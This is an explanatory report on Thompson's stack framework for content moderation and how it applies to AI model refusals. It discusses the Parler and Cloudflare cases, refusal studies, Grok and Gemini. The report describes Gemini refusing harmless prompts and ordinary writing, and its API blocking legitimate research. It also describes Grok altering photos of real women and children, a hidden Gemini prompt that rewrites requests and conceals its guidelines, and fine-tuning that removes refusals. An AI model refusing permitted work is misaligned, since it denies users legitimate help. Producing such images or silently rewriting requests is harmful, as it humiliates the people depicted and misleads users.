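# Ben Thompson's "Moderation in Infrastructure" and AI model refusals

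## What did "Moderation in Infrastructure" argue, and what prompted it?

"Moderation in Infrastructure" is an essay that the technology analyst Ben Thompson published in March 2021 in his newsletter, Stratechery. It discusses which internet companies should police what people say and do online, and how strictly. He argued that this depends on how close a company is to the public. A social network may remove what it likes, while a company that only connects people to the internet should turn away only what the law forbids. Companies in between, which rent out servers or process card payments, should stay close to that legal standard, with some room for exceptions. Thompson was writing about websites and social media, but others have since applied his framework to AI systems that refuse users' requests, including the researcher Nathan Lambert, who applied it to language models.

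In this framework, the internet is a stack of services that an online product depends on, from the app a person uses down to the network connection. The top layer is user-facing platforms, such as Facebook or a chatbot, which people publish to or use directly. The middle layer is infrastructure, the services other companies build on, such as cloud hosting, payments and protection against attacks. The bottom layer is access, which internet providers supply. Deplatforming means removing a person or a service from a platform or from the infrastructure it needs. A company follows the legality standard if it turns away only what the law forbids. Due process, in this debate, means rules that a company publishes in advance, applies consistently and lets people challenge.

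A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which developers can build many products. Other companies' software sends requests to it through an interface called an API. An open-weight model has files that anyone can download, run and alter. A refusal occurs when a model declines to do what someone asked, whether because of its training, a filter or its maker's policy.

### The removals of January 2021

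On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump marched on Congress to try to overturn the presidential election result, and the march turned into a deadly riot at the US Capitol. PBS reported that Twitter suspended Trump's account for 12 hours after he posted a video that praised the rioters and repeated false claims of election fraud. Facebook banned him indefinitely on 7 January. Twitter banned him permanently the next day, citing the risk of further incitement of violence, according to Poynter (2021).

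Those decisions were made at the top of the stack, but over the same weekend companies further down it removed Parler, a social network that presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and moderated as little as it could. Gurman and Day (2021), in *Apple, Amazon remove Parler over accusations the platform helped incite Capitol attacks*, listed it among the networks people had used to organize the riot. Google dropped Parler's app from its Play store on Friday 8 January. Apple followed on Saturday and said the app would stay out until Parler dealt with threats to people's safety, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. The same day, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that hosted Parler, gave notice that it would suspend the account at 11:59 on Sunday night, and Parler was offline before Monday morning.

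Stripe, which handles card payments for millions of online businesses, also acted that weekend, suspending the Trump campaign's accounts. Silicon Republic dated the first report to Sunday 10 January. Fox Business' *Stripe stops processing payments for Trump campaign website* cited unnamed sources who said the campaign had violated Stripe's policies against encouraging violence. Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, later told Thompson that Stripe had suspended only the accounts held by the campaign itself, and had not cut off Parler or the separate fundraising platforms that used Stripe to collect money for Trump.

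Thompson had argued for the bans on Trump. Political leaders abroad, including German chancellor Angela Merkel, objected to the bans because they thought legislators, not company managers, should decide the limits of speech. In the March essay, Thompson maintained that Facebook and Twitter have every right to police their own platforms, and perhaps an obligation to do so. He wrote that an open internet balances that power, and that infrastructure companies are responsible for keeping it open.

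### Broadcasting at the top, access at the bottom

Thompson had first drawn this distinction in 2019, in Stratechery's *A Framework for Moderation*. It argued that the top of the stack is about broadcasting, or reaching as many people as possible, and that nobody has a right to an audience. The bottom is about access, or being able to speak or listen at all. Thompson therefore thought companies should have more discretion, and even responsibility, to remove content the higher they sit in the stack, and should increasingly limit removals to illegal content the lower they sit.

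Part of the case for giving platforms at the top of the stack discretion over moderation is legal. Section 230, a provision of US law, lets online services take down material they find objectionable without becoming liable as the publisher of everything they leave up. Because the law only establishes what American platforms may do, the case that they should moderate depends mainly on three other points. First, people banned from one platform can post on a rival or set up a website. Second, platforms amplify what they carry, especially if they run recommendation algorithms, and Thompson thought this obliged them to moderate more aggressively than a distributor would. Third, infrastructure companies are not accountable to end users. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, described this to Thompson as a problem of due process, because a company deep in the stack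 cannot be transparent with people who never deal with it, and they cannot judge whether it is consistent.

These arguments depend on one another. It is hard to tell a banned user to go elsewhere if no alternative can exist, and a small rival to Facebook needs companies to host it and protect it from attacks. Once those companies also select customers by content, Facebook's own discretion becomes harder to defend. Thompson made this argument about Cloudflare specifically, and it has the advantage of requiring only the belief that platforms should face competition, not a particular view of free speech.

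Thompson wrote the 2019 essay, though, in response to a case in which he thought an infrastructure company had been right to drop a customer. The customer was 8chan, an anonymous forum where a gunman had posted a screed before killing 20 people in El Paso, Texas. The attackers in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Poway, California, had done the same earlier that year. Cloudflare protected the forum from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with junk traffic until it fails, but did not host it. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince described the forum as lawless by design but conceded that it might not have broken the letter of the law. He also expected it to find another provider, as the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer had done after Cloudflare dropped it in 2017.

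Thompson worried that dropping a legal site would show that an infrastructure company's service is open to negotiation, and that governments in other countries would notice. He took seriously the objection that removal achieves nothing because such sites come back, but rejected it because making a forum harder to find has some value when using the forum is what makes people committed enough to look for it. He concluded that user-facing platforms should make these decisions, but that someone else has to if they won't. Under his framework, infrastructure companies should therefore use legality as their default standard but act as a backstop when platforms refuse to moderate.

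### What the 2021 essay added for the middle

The 2019 essay had covered the top and bottom of the stack at length but, apart from the Cloudflare case, had little about the layers between. To fill the gap, Thompson interviewed four executives: Collison; Prince; Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud; and Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud. He found that they largely agreed, so he let them make most of the case themselves in Stratechery. Their agreement calls for some caution, since all four sell infrastructure and a rule that leaves hard decisions to their customers also saves their companies a lot of trouble. Cloudflare had admitted in *Unpacking the Stack and Addressing Complaints about Content* (2019) that it might have found a sharp split between infrastructure and content services because it was looking for one.

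Smith supplied the most usable test of where the line falls. He named three criteria for a service that should review individual items:

- it controls the posting or removal of individual pieces of content;
- it faces the public;
- its content has a greater tendency to go viral.

When a service meets all three, or even two, people expect it to examine individual posts, especially for material such as violent extremism or child exploitation. The cloud platform that hosts the service usually does not meet them, but Smith thought it should still ask whether the service as a whole makes reasonable efforts to moderate. For example, he said Microsoft would not be comfortable hosting Gab, a social network with very light moderation, if Gab told Azure that it did not moderate and did not intend to.

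Otherwise, companies at each layer are responsible for moderating that layer. Collison thought this was the only workable arrangement in a free society, because the alternative would subject everyone to the content policy of the strictest company deep in the stack. This is also why Stripe suspended the campaign's own accounts, where it dealt with the campaign directly, but took no action against the fundraising platforms. Kurian's reason was more practical. A Google Cloud customer may run one application for many client organizations, and Google often has no technical way to cut off a client that breaks the rules without shutting down the others. Google therefore tells its customer, with whom it has a contract, to enforce the terms.

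The executives also wanted rules to come before action. Smith preferred to warn a questionable customer before it signed up and to give an existing one time to find another supplier, rather than call at noon to say that service would end in two hours. Kurian said Google revises its acceptable use policy, the contract terms that list what customers may not do, every six to twelve months and tries not to revise it in reaction to a crisis. Google acts quickly against illegal conduct. When conduct is lawful but debatable, it does nothing by default, then considers whether the next version of the policy should forbid it. This approach is looser than the legality standard because a cloud company can still ban lawful conduct, but customers get notice first.

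Prince described removal as a last resort, using 8chan as his example. He told Thompson that responsibility for a post lies first with the user who wrote it, then perhaps with the platform, then the host, and only eventually with the network. Occasionally, however, everyone earlier in that chain ignores the law and the platform exists to thwart it, so the decision falls to the network. Prince was unsure whether Parler was such a case or a young company that was overwhelmed.

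Thompson wrote that if AWS found Parler unacceptable "it should have moved sooner", as Microsoft appeared to have done with Gab. He blamed the seeming arbitrariness of the decision on a lack of proactive management. He did not argue that AWS should have kept Parler, or that infrastructure companies may never remove a customer. Collison similarly complained about sudden moments when companies flock together, which he thought were bad conditions for making decisions.

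Thompson could not get an interview with anyone at AWS, and relied on a court filing in which the company said it had warned Parler repeatedly from November 2020. But Parler's chief executive, John Matze, told the court that AWS had seemed keen to expand the relationship and first declared a breach only hours before the shutdown. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) went against Parler. One clause of Parler's contract allowed 30 days to cure a breach, but the next let AWS suspend service immediately upon notice. Parler did not deny that posts on its site broke the rules, and acknowledged a backlog of some 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. The ruling does not quite settle Thompson's complaint, which was about process rather than contract law. In its 9 January notice to Parler, AWS cited that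 week's events as a reason for acting, which fits the charge that it was responding to the moment. The earlier warnings, if they were as clear as AWS said, are evidence against that charge.

The essay ends by asking which country's laws should govern moderation, a question on which the four executives disagreed. Kurian and Smith favoured a single worldwide policy, since software and moderators that behave differently in each country are expensive and prone to error. Prince expected countries to set their own rules, and thought this tolerable if those rules applied only within each country's borders, respected basic human rights, and let people know which law had led to a removal and where to complain. Thompson sided with Prince. Smith's preference for consistency worried him because a company that wants one rule everywhere will be tempted to adopt whatever satisfies the strictest government,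 and so impose that government's limits on the whole internet. American social networks might moderate too aggressively while foreign rules, applied globally by the big cloud companies, shut out the competitors that were supposed to be the remedy. He advised cloud companies to prepare for separate national policies and to commit early to neutrality and due process, with a strong bias towards leaving customers alone.

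### Does the line hold under pressure?

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, doubted that it would. He argued in Techdirt's *The Inexorable Push For Infrastructure Moderation* (September 2021) that once the public accepts that platforms ought to remove harmful lawful speech, new platforms will compete by removing less, as Parler did, and attention then shifts to the companies that keep those platforms running. Users also move from public feeds into private groups and encrypted chats, where the platform can do little. Zittrain attributed the pressure to a change in how people think about speech online, from a framework of rights to one closer to public health, in which people weigh harms and expect whoever can reduce them to do so. Under that framework, a company's place in the stack does little to excuse it from acting.

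Cloudflare soon faced a test. In August 2022, the transgender streamer Clara Sorrenti led a campaign to make it drop Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users stalked and harassed people, including her. Cloudflare responded on 31 August with *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, in which Prince and Starzak compared withdrawing protection from attack to a fire department refusing to save the homes of bad people. They wrote that after Cloudflare removed the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments made many more demands that it drop human rights organizations, often quoting its own reasoning back at it. They had concluded that Cloudflare should not have the power to withdraw this protection.

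Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince cited an immediate threat to human life and said the police were moving too slowly to address it. He insisted that the policy stood, that the case should not be treated as a precedent, and that the campaign was not the direct cause. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2022) called the decision an about-face. The pressure mattered even by Prince's own account, because he said the escalating threats came from forum users who felt attacked by the campaign. Alissa Starzak, Cloudflare's head of public policy, gave much the same account in Moderated Content's 2022 podcast *Content Moderation in the Stack*. She said that the principles still held and that the difficulty was deciding what to do when the legal process is too slow to address the danger.

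Critics of Cloudflare thought the principle had been wrong for this customer from the start. Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* pointed out that the company's service also concealed who hosted the forum, so nobody could complain to the host. This is a problem for the idea of leaving each layer to police itself, which assumes that outsiders can find the layer responsible.

In his reply, *Further Thoughts On Cloudflare And Infrastructure Moderation*, Techdirt editor Mike Masnick conceded that Cloudflare was right to act and had acted far too late, but he still denied that the layers are all alike. He argued that anyone who thinks every infrastructure company should be free to drop people it dislikes must be ready to say the same of phone companies and broadband providers. On this view, an exception for emergencies leaves the default in place. Cloudflare's record gives him some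 support, since the company said it received thousands of calls a day to withdraw security services over content, and it gave way in three well-known cases in five years.

Cloudflare may not be typical, because it is unusually public about its decisions. *A Principled Approach to Infrastructure Moderation* (Goodman, 2024) collects many less publicized examples, including payment companies that cut off booksellers and story archives over lawful sexual material. Stripe, whose chief executive spoke to Thompson about neutrality, had itself dropped Gab in 2018. Such decisions also predate Parler, since AWS stopped hosting WikiLeaks in 2010 after the site published classified US documents. Zittrain's prediction seems to describe accurately what companies do. Goodman also addresses what they should do, accepting a limited role for infrastructure moderation, governed by rules. Under these rules,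 a provider should first notify the service closest to the content, then try milder measures such as a temporary suspension. It should withdraw service entirely only if those fail and the harm is clear without much context, as with a credible incitement to violence. It should also publish its policies and report what it does under them.

That still leaves the provider reviewing its own decisions. In Techdirt's *An (Im)perfect Way Forward On Infrastructure Moderation*, Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, proposed that infrastructure companies jointly fund an outside panel to review them, but he admitted that a panel without real authority would create only false accountability. Cloudflare had gone further in 2019, saying that due process for basic internet services requires outsiders both to write the rules and to apply them. By Prince's account, no such mechanism existed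 when the Kiwi Farms emergency came, and Cloudflare decided alone.

Which services count as infrastructure is also open to some doubt. Phone users see an app store as a shop, while developers see it as a gatekeeper, so its layer depends on whose view is taken. Zittrain noted that his students increasingly wanted Facebook to remove false information about polling dates from its news feed, mostly did not want phone companies to remove the same message from texts, and were undecided about Facebook Messenger. He suggested that a service's dominance may matter as much as its position. In discussing remedies, Goodman similarly argues that a removal by Apple or Google does more damage than one by a domain registrar, because a banned service can choose among hundreds of registrars but has very few other app stores to turn to.

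## Where in the stack does an AI model sit?

"Moderation in Infrastructure" does not discuss AI models. Nathan Lambert, who studies how to train them, added them to Thompson's chart in October 2023, in the Interconnects article *LLMs are computing platforms*. He distinguished base models from chat models. A base model has only learned, from a vast amount of writing, to predict the next piece of text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to hold a conversation and decline some requests. Lambert put base models in the infrastructure zone but distinctly above AWS, because he saw them as "slightly curated forms of the internet". He put chat models higher, with more restrictions.

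One of his reasons was commercial, since he expected a company that filtered its base model to lose customers to a rival with a more helpful one. The other was that whoever builds a particular product can better foresee what will go wrong in it. He worried less about someone generating hate speech on a home computer than about a model in a product for children, who might prompt it into saying awful things. He thought the models of the time, probably including GPT-4, were acceptable to release with no filter.

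Lambert's argument led him to a conclusion he admitted he would not have sought. The strongest base models would be available only through an API, because they need to be unfiltered but may be unsafe to release openly. Chat models would be released as open weights with moderately heavy filters. A reader replied that further training could undo those filters for perhaps 1–5% of the original training cost. Lambert has since defended open weights more firmly. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, he argued in a summary on Play Podcasts that the backlash against open models could weaken cybersecurity.

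Lambert borrowed from Thompson loosely. He credited the chart to "Stratechery's framework for moderation", the 2019 article, and did not mention the 2021 essay by title. He also wrote that people accepted Parler's removal from the app stores but would have thought it too far for AWS to stop hosting Parler. AWS did stop hosting it, and in Stratechery's *Moderation in Infrastructure* Thompson objected only to the timing and the process, without judging what Apple and Google had done. Lambert's version therefore makes infrastructure sound more strictly neutral than Thompson's does.

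Other writers have reached similar positions without naming Thompson. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from misuse, and the policy researchers Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan start from net neutrality, the principle that broadband providers should not discriminate between the services they carry.

### One request at three positions

Suppose someone runs an open-weight model at home and asks it for a harsh satirical sketch about a head of state, which is lawful where they live. No company receives the request, so the model's maker could influence the answer only through training before release. Thompson's framework suggests the maker should not train the model to refuse lawful satire. The person who publishes the sketch is responsible for it, and a social network that spreads it can apply its own rules.

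Now suppose a magazine's writing tool sends the request through an API. The model provider is in the middle of the stack, with a customer between it and the user. Under the framework, it should use legality as its default standard and let the customer decide how harsh the output can be. A magazine may want jokes that a homework app would block. If the tool is also sold in Thailand, where insulting the king is a crime, the provider may have to refuse there. By Thompson's reasoning about national laws, it should not refuse elsewhere just to keep its policy uniform.

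Leaving this to customers is a problem because they can add restrictions more easily than they can remove them. The homework app can put a filter on a permissive model, but the magazine cannot easily undo a refusal that the provider trained in. This resembles Patrick Collison's worry about strict companies deep in the stack.

A company that runs a consumer chatbot has more freedom to refuse. Thompson described moderation at the top of the stack as left to the discretion of managers who want the broadest possible customer base, and some of them will want a bland product. But his framework gives them little positive reason to refuse satire. He based platforms' duty to moderate on amplification, and a chatbot that writes a sketch for one person has not amplified it.

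Brad Smith's three criteria for which services should review individual items produce a similar ordering. Smith proposed them for online services that host other people's content. Neither he nor Thompson applied them to AI models, so the results below extend his test.

| Where the model is | Can the provider act on a single item? | Does it face the public? | Does the content tend to go viral? |
|---|---|---|---|
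| Open-weight model on a user's own computer | No | No | No |
| Model behind another company's product | Yes | No | Depends on the product |
| Consumer chatbot | Yes | Yes | Not by itself, since an answer is private until someone shares it |
| Chatbot that replies publicly on a social network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary chatbot meets two of the three conditions in Smith's test, which under that test is enough for some review of individual items. But Smith had much graver material than satire in mind, so this is only a weak reason to refuse the sketch.

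The API is harder to classify. Google Cloud often cannot cut off one client of an application without cutting off the others, but a model provider can decline one request and answer the next. If the provider should still refrain from moderating, the reason must be that the decision belongs to its customer or that the provider knows too little to decide well.

### How web and API versions differ in practice

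If companies followed Thompson's framework, their chatbots would be clearly stricter than their APIs. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the two for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5. They wrote 100 statements, split equally between religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other sensitive subjects such as violence and drugs. The statements ranged from a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square to a request for help killing the leader of the user's country. They submitted each statement to both models through the API and the public website during one week in October 2025, and collected 400 answers.

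Two of the researchers, working together, then judged which answer in each pair was more moderated. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged the pairs. The table shows the share of statements for which each judge thought one version was stricter than the other.

| Judge | Gemini: web stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
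| Human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

All the judges found the websites stricter than the APIs overall, but the human annotators found a gap of only two statements in a hundred for each model. The judges disagreed partly over whether a warning attached to a full answer counts as moderation. A separate classifier, which scored answers one at a time, labeled 86% of ChatGPT's web answers as moderated, against 26% of its API answers. For Gemini the API was stricter, with 89% of answers labeled as moderated against 78% on the web. The study included no harmless statements for comparison, and it could not establish whether the differences came from deliberate policy or technical settings.

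The human ratings also suggest that the API and web versions share most of their caution. The annotators counted 55% of Gemini's API answers as moderated, against 57% on the web, and the figures for ChatGPT were 58% and 60%. Some of the statements deserved a refusal anywhere, but a provider that kept its API close to the legality standard would probably show a wider gap. The researchers had also planned to use Gemini through its API as a third AI judge, but it blocked every attempt, citing safety, even though the purpose was legitimate research.

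Lipphardt and colleagues' strongest objection is that neither company tells users that the versions may treat the same request differently. Thompson's framework would allow the difference, but its emphasis on due process would favour telling users about it.

### The case for treating models as infrastructure

A model's input often doesn't show what its output will be used for. Narayanan and Kapoor based their argument on this point in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. Their main example was phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the linked web page, which the model never receives. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write emails at all. Disinformation raises a similar problem, because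 someone can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. If developers rely on the model instead, it will miss real misuse and refuse innocent requests "like an overzealous censor". The satirical sketch fits this argument well because the model cannot determine whether it will appear in a magazine or under a false name in a harassment campaign, whereas the magazine's editors know what they are publishing.

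Narayanan and Kapoor thought that providers should still act against misuse. A company that hosts a model can review an account's requests, which may number in the hundreds, identify misuse that no single request would reveal, and suspend the account. This is similar to Smith's view that a cloud host should judge a service as a whole instead of ruling on individual posts.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts many of the essay's points but rejects its general rule. The reply argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the application, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgment. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports a more specific objection, that some outputs are harmful in themselves and are most efficiently prevented during model development. Narayanan and Kapoor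 had already allowed for a few such exceptions, including sexual images of children.

A separate argument for treating models as infrastructure concerns competition. In *AI Neutrality*, a January 2026 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali and Rajan describe four layers: chips, cloud computing, foundation models and applications. They want Congress to ban foundation-model providers from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in price, access, speed or quality of service. The rule would also stop providers from favouring their own products, or companies they have invested in. Their draft law would prohibit providers from charging customers for switching to another model, or using an application's private business information to compete with it. Providers could still act against illegal activity, fraud and security threats.

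Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude models. An Anthropic spokesperson cited the need to save capacity for lasting partnerships, and co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. In January 2026, Anthropic went a step further up the stack and curtailed xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, another coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was a customer of Anthropic's customer. Under Collison's approach, Cursor would have made that decision.

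The proposal is about commercial discrimination, not refusals, and neither of Anthropic's stated reasons for cutting off Windsurf concerned what people had asked Claude to write. A provider that refused satire to every customer would be treating them all alike. It might break the neutrality rule if its own chatbot wrote sketches that it would not write for the magazine, since the rule covers a provider's own uses, but Ramzanali and Rajan do not discuss that possibility. Their draft would also require providers to publish their policies on denying service, which is the part closest to Thompson's idea of due process.

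They also cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of spending on model APIs. Thompson's point that banned users can go elsewhere is weaker in such a concentrated market. If all three companies trained their models to refuse the same lawful request, a developer would have few other hosted models of similar quality and might have to turn to an open-weight one.

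### Carrying content and composing it

The services in Thompson's stack mostly carry or support things that other people made. Facebook did not write the posts it removed, and AWS did not write Parler's. A model creates the sketch itself, and this weakens the comparison with infrastructure in two ways.

Under Section 230, as quoted by Stratechery, a service is not to be treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". That phrase describes a user's post much better than a chatbot's answer. Morally, a company whose model wrote the content belongs near the start of Matthew Prince's chain of responsibility, beside the user who asked for it. It seems reasonable for the company to have some say over what it helps create, as a ghostwriter does.

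The distinction also makes a refusal less serious than removal from infrastructure. Parler's whole site went offline when AWS dropped it, but a user can still write and publish a sketch that a chatbot declined to write.

Someone who favours the infrastructure view can reply that the user decides what gets written. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things, and few people think a computer's maker should approve each document. Lambert placed base models in the infrastructure zone but did not find such comparisons with tools helpful, because one could say the same of the internet, which people like moderated. He also expected language models to become a central way people use the internet. If he is right, telling people to write the sketch themselves will become a less satisfactory answer.

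Open-weight models raise a different objection, because their makers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. An infrastructure company can be lenient at first because it can drop a customer later, but the maker of an open-weight model has to decide how lenient to be before release, without knowing who will use it. The maker therefore has reason to be more cautious than the model's distance from the public would suggest.

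It is less clear how much that caution achieves, since users can train the refusals away. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* says guardrails are modestly effective on hosted models but sophisticated users can turn to open ones, so policy has to deal with the effects of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend comparing the risk a new open model adds with the risk from tools that already exist. By that measure, they found in 2024 that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in making intimate images of people without consent. The vulnerability finding predates models such as Claude Mythos and may no longer hold for the strongest ones.

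### The Grok images

AI-altered intimate images became a public scandal in January 2026. People on the social network X had been asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. A user could make the request in a public reply to someone's photograph, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same conversation. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature.

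Critics of the infrastructure view can point out that Grok made these pictures rather than merely carrying them. A company that declined to check individual requests would have gone on making them. The legality standard would have ruled out some of the worst, since sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere. But a fake picture of an adult in a bikini is not clearly illegal in every country, although it can humiliate the person in it.

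Defenders can answer that, on X, Grok was not infrastructure. It met all three of Smith's criteria because it could act on individual requests, was public-facing, and published its pictures where they could spread. Thompson's framework calls for the most active moderation in that position. The argument about context also favours refusal, because the application often had evidence that a stranger was asking it to undress someone else. On this reading, xAI failed as the operator of a user-facing platform, and the case is no reason for API providers to refuse satire.

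That answer works less well if the same request comes through an API from an app made only to undress people in photographs. The app's owner will not refuse, so the decision falls to the model provider, as it fell to Cloudflare with 8chan. The provider can cut off the app, but it can also train the model not to make such images for anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to their rule that safety depends on context. They corrected it after a reader objected that a model cannot know whether the person pictured has agreed. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to refuse all nude images, because this inconveniences legitimate users much less than refusing all emails would. By the same reasoning, a provider has little reason to refuse satire, since doing so would block a great deal of legitimate political speech to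 prevent occasional abuse. This reasoning does not help with an image model that someone runs at home, because any refusal is easy to remove and the platforms where the pictures appear have to deal with them.

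## Was Gemini's 2024 image failure a case of censorship under this framework?

Two years before the Grok scandal over pictures that a chatbot should have refused to make, Google got into trouble because its chatbot made pictures of people that were plainly wrong and refused to make others for no good reason. Google added image generation to the chatbot on 1 February 2024 and renamed it from Bard to Gemini a week later, according to Google's release notes. Users were soon posting pictures of female popes and Black men in Nazi uniforms, which Gemini had produced from ordinary prompts. Some also found that it would not draw white people, though it drew people of other ethnicities.

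Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, listed Elon Musk among the critics who called the company "woke". Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* that Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on Thursday 22 February, the same week the pictures went viral.

The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for football players or a person walking a dog, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense, such as those about a specific historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.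 Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

The feature stayed off for six months. Google announced its return on 28 August (SiliconANGLE, 2024). It was offered first to paying users, in English, with a newer image model called Imagen 3 (Google, *New in Gemini*). Google still barred realistic pictures of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Some free accounts got the feature back in early 2025 (Li, *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*).

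### Altering a request and refusing it

Only the second fault Raghavan described is a refusal. Users know when a request has been refused, and can rephrase it or try another tool. If the system alters the request instead, they get a picture and may assume it shows what they asked for. People noticed the changes in Gemini's pictures of popes and Nazi soldiers because they already knew roughly what those should look like. They would have been less likely to notice the same change in a picture of an unfamiliar event.

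Google may also have hidden the change. Stratechery's *Aggregator's AI Risk* reproduced text that a Twitter user claimed to have extracted from Gemini. The text instructed the model to specify different genders and ethnicities whenever the user had not, and not to reveal these guidelines. Thompson had not extracted the text himself, but he thought it matched the pictures.

Thompson's framework has no obvious place for adding words to a user's request. It deals with companies that remove posts or drop customers. A refusal is at least similar to that, but adding words is more like a social network rewriting a post before publishing it. "Censorship" is therefore an awkward name for the more famous half of the Gemini failure, whether or not it fits the refusals.

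### Thompson's two responses

While the dispute was still only about images, Thompson wrote that the most generous reading was that Google was scared of criticism, and he thought it shameful to alter history for that reason. Users then began testing Gemini's written answers, and Thompson listed some of what they found in *Gemini and Google's Culture*, published in Stratechery the following week. Gemini would not help to promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or sell a goldfish. It also gave no clear answer when asked whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm.

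Thompson did not see such answers as timid, so he looked to Google's culture for an explanation. He compared Google with Microsoft, whose employees once held a mock funeral for the iPhone because years of Windows dominance had led them to think they could not lose. He argued that dominance in search had similarly led people at Google to believe they had a right, and even a duty, to tell users what to think. He wanted the company to remove employees who saw it as a means to political ends, along with the managers who had let them act unchecked, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

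Yet Thompson thought Google was within its rights, calling it the "prerogative" of Google or OpenAI to train models to have whatever viewpoint they want. He argued that freedom then required an open market of alternatives, which meant letting open-source models flourish. This resembles his 2021 argument that Facebook's discretion is tolerable as long as rivals can find companies to host them, though he did not draw the parallel himself. In AI, open models make such competition possible.

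*Aggregator's AI Risk* followed about a week later, after Axios reported that Meta's image tool, Imagine, was making the same kinds of mistakes. It showed Black popes when asked for a group of popes, a group of Asian women for "a group of people in American colonial times", and only women for professional American football players. Thompson could not check this because the tool had stopped working for him, although Meta denied disabling it. He accepted that the report undercut the idea that Google was unique. It also weakens his first essay, since one company's culture is hard to blame for a fault that two companies share.

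The second essay better explains why such disputes arise. Thompson calls companies such as Google and Meta Aggregators because they become powerful by attracting users, so that suppliers have to come to them. Aggregators have enormous costs ($223 billion for Google in 2023), which they cover by serving nearly everyone. Google could do this with search even when users disagreed about politics, because search returned many links and let each person choose. Trump's supporters could still find what they were looking for, whatever Google's employees felt about his election in 2016.

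A chatbot gives one answer, and Thompson argued that no single answer can please everyone. He expected that many other people would have been offended if Google had pushed Gemini too far in the other direction. Users who dislike an AI's moral outlook have a strong reason to go elsewhere, which is a serious problem for an Aggregator.

Thompson suggested personalised AI as a solution. A company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to each user's request. Google already had a method for matching advertisements to topics that a person's browser had recorded, and Thompson imagined it using something similar to choose the most suitable system prompt for each user from a collection it would publish. He admitted that this might be even better than existing feeds at giving people with the "wrong" beliefs what they wanted to see.

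The argument applies better to Raghavan's example of a dog walker than to the images of popes. No ethnicity is correct for an unspecified person with a dog, so any default will annoy somebody, and a personal setting might help. A picture of real history can be wrong, and it would be odd to make accuracy a personal setting. "One answer" is also a slight exaggeration for images, because users could ask for more versions from the day the feature launched, though asking again achieves little if every version follows the same hidden instruction.

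### What the stack adds

Neither essay mentions a company's position in the stack. Thompson's arguments against Google concern culture, competition and product design, so any verdict under his moderation framework extends what he wrote. Under that framework, the Gemini app's failure is fairly easy to classify as a bad product decision rather than censorship. People use the app directly, which puts it at the top of the stack, where Thompson left moderation to each company's discretion. Google was therefore entitled to generate implausible images of Vikings and refuse harmless prompts, and dissatisfied users' remedy was to choose another product.

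That remedy may be weaker for a chatbot than it was for a social network. A Facebook user who dislikes one post can scroll to another by a different author, but a chatbot user sees only what the company's model produces. If the company is also dominant, many people see its mistakes with nothing to compare them to. Going by the Meta report, a user who left Gemini for Imagine might have got much the same popes. Google can also reach people who never looked for a chatbot. By early 2025, as Li noted, it let users generate pictures of people from the Gemini panel in Gmail, Docs and Slides.

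In another respect, leaving Gemini is easier than leaving Facebook. A person banned from Facebook loses an audience that will not follow them to a rival, and Thompson thought such network effects made it almost impossible for alternatives to be as attractive. Somebody who wants a picture of a Viking needs no audience and can send the same prompt to another service in a minute. Google also backed down quickly in February 2024, though probably more because of bad publicity than lost customers.

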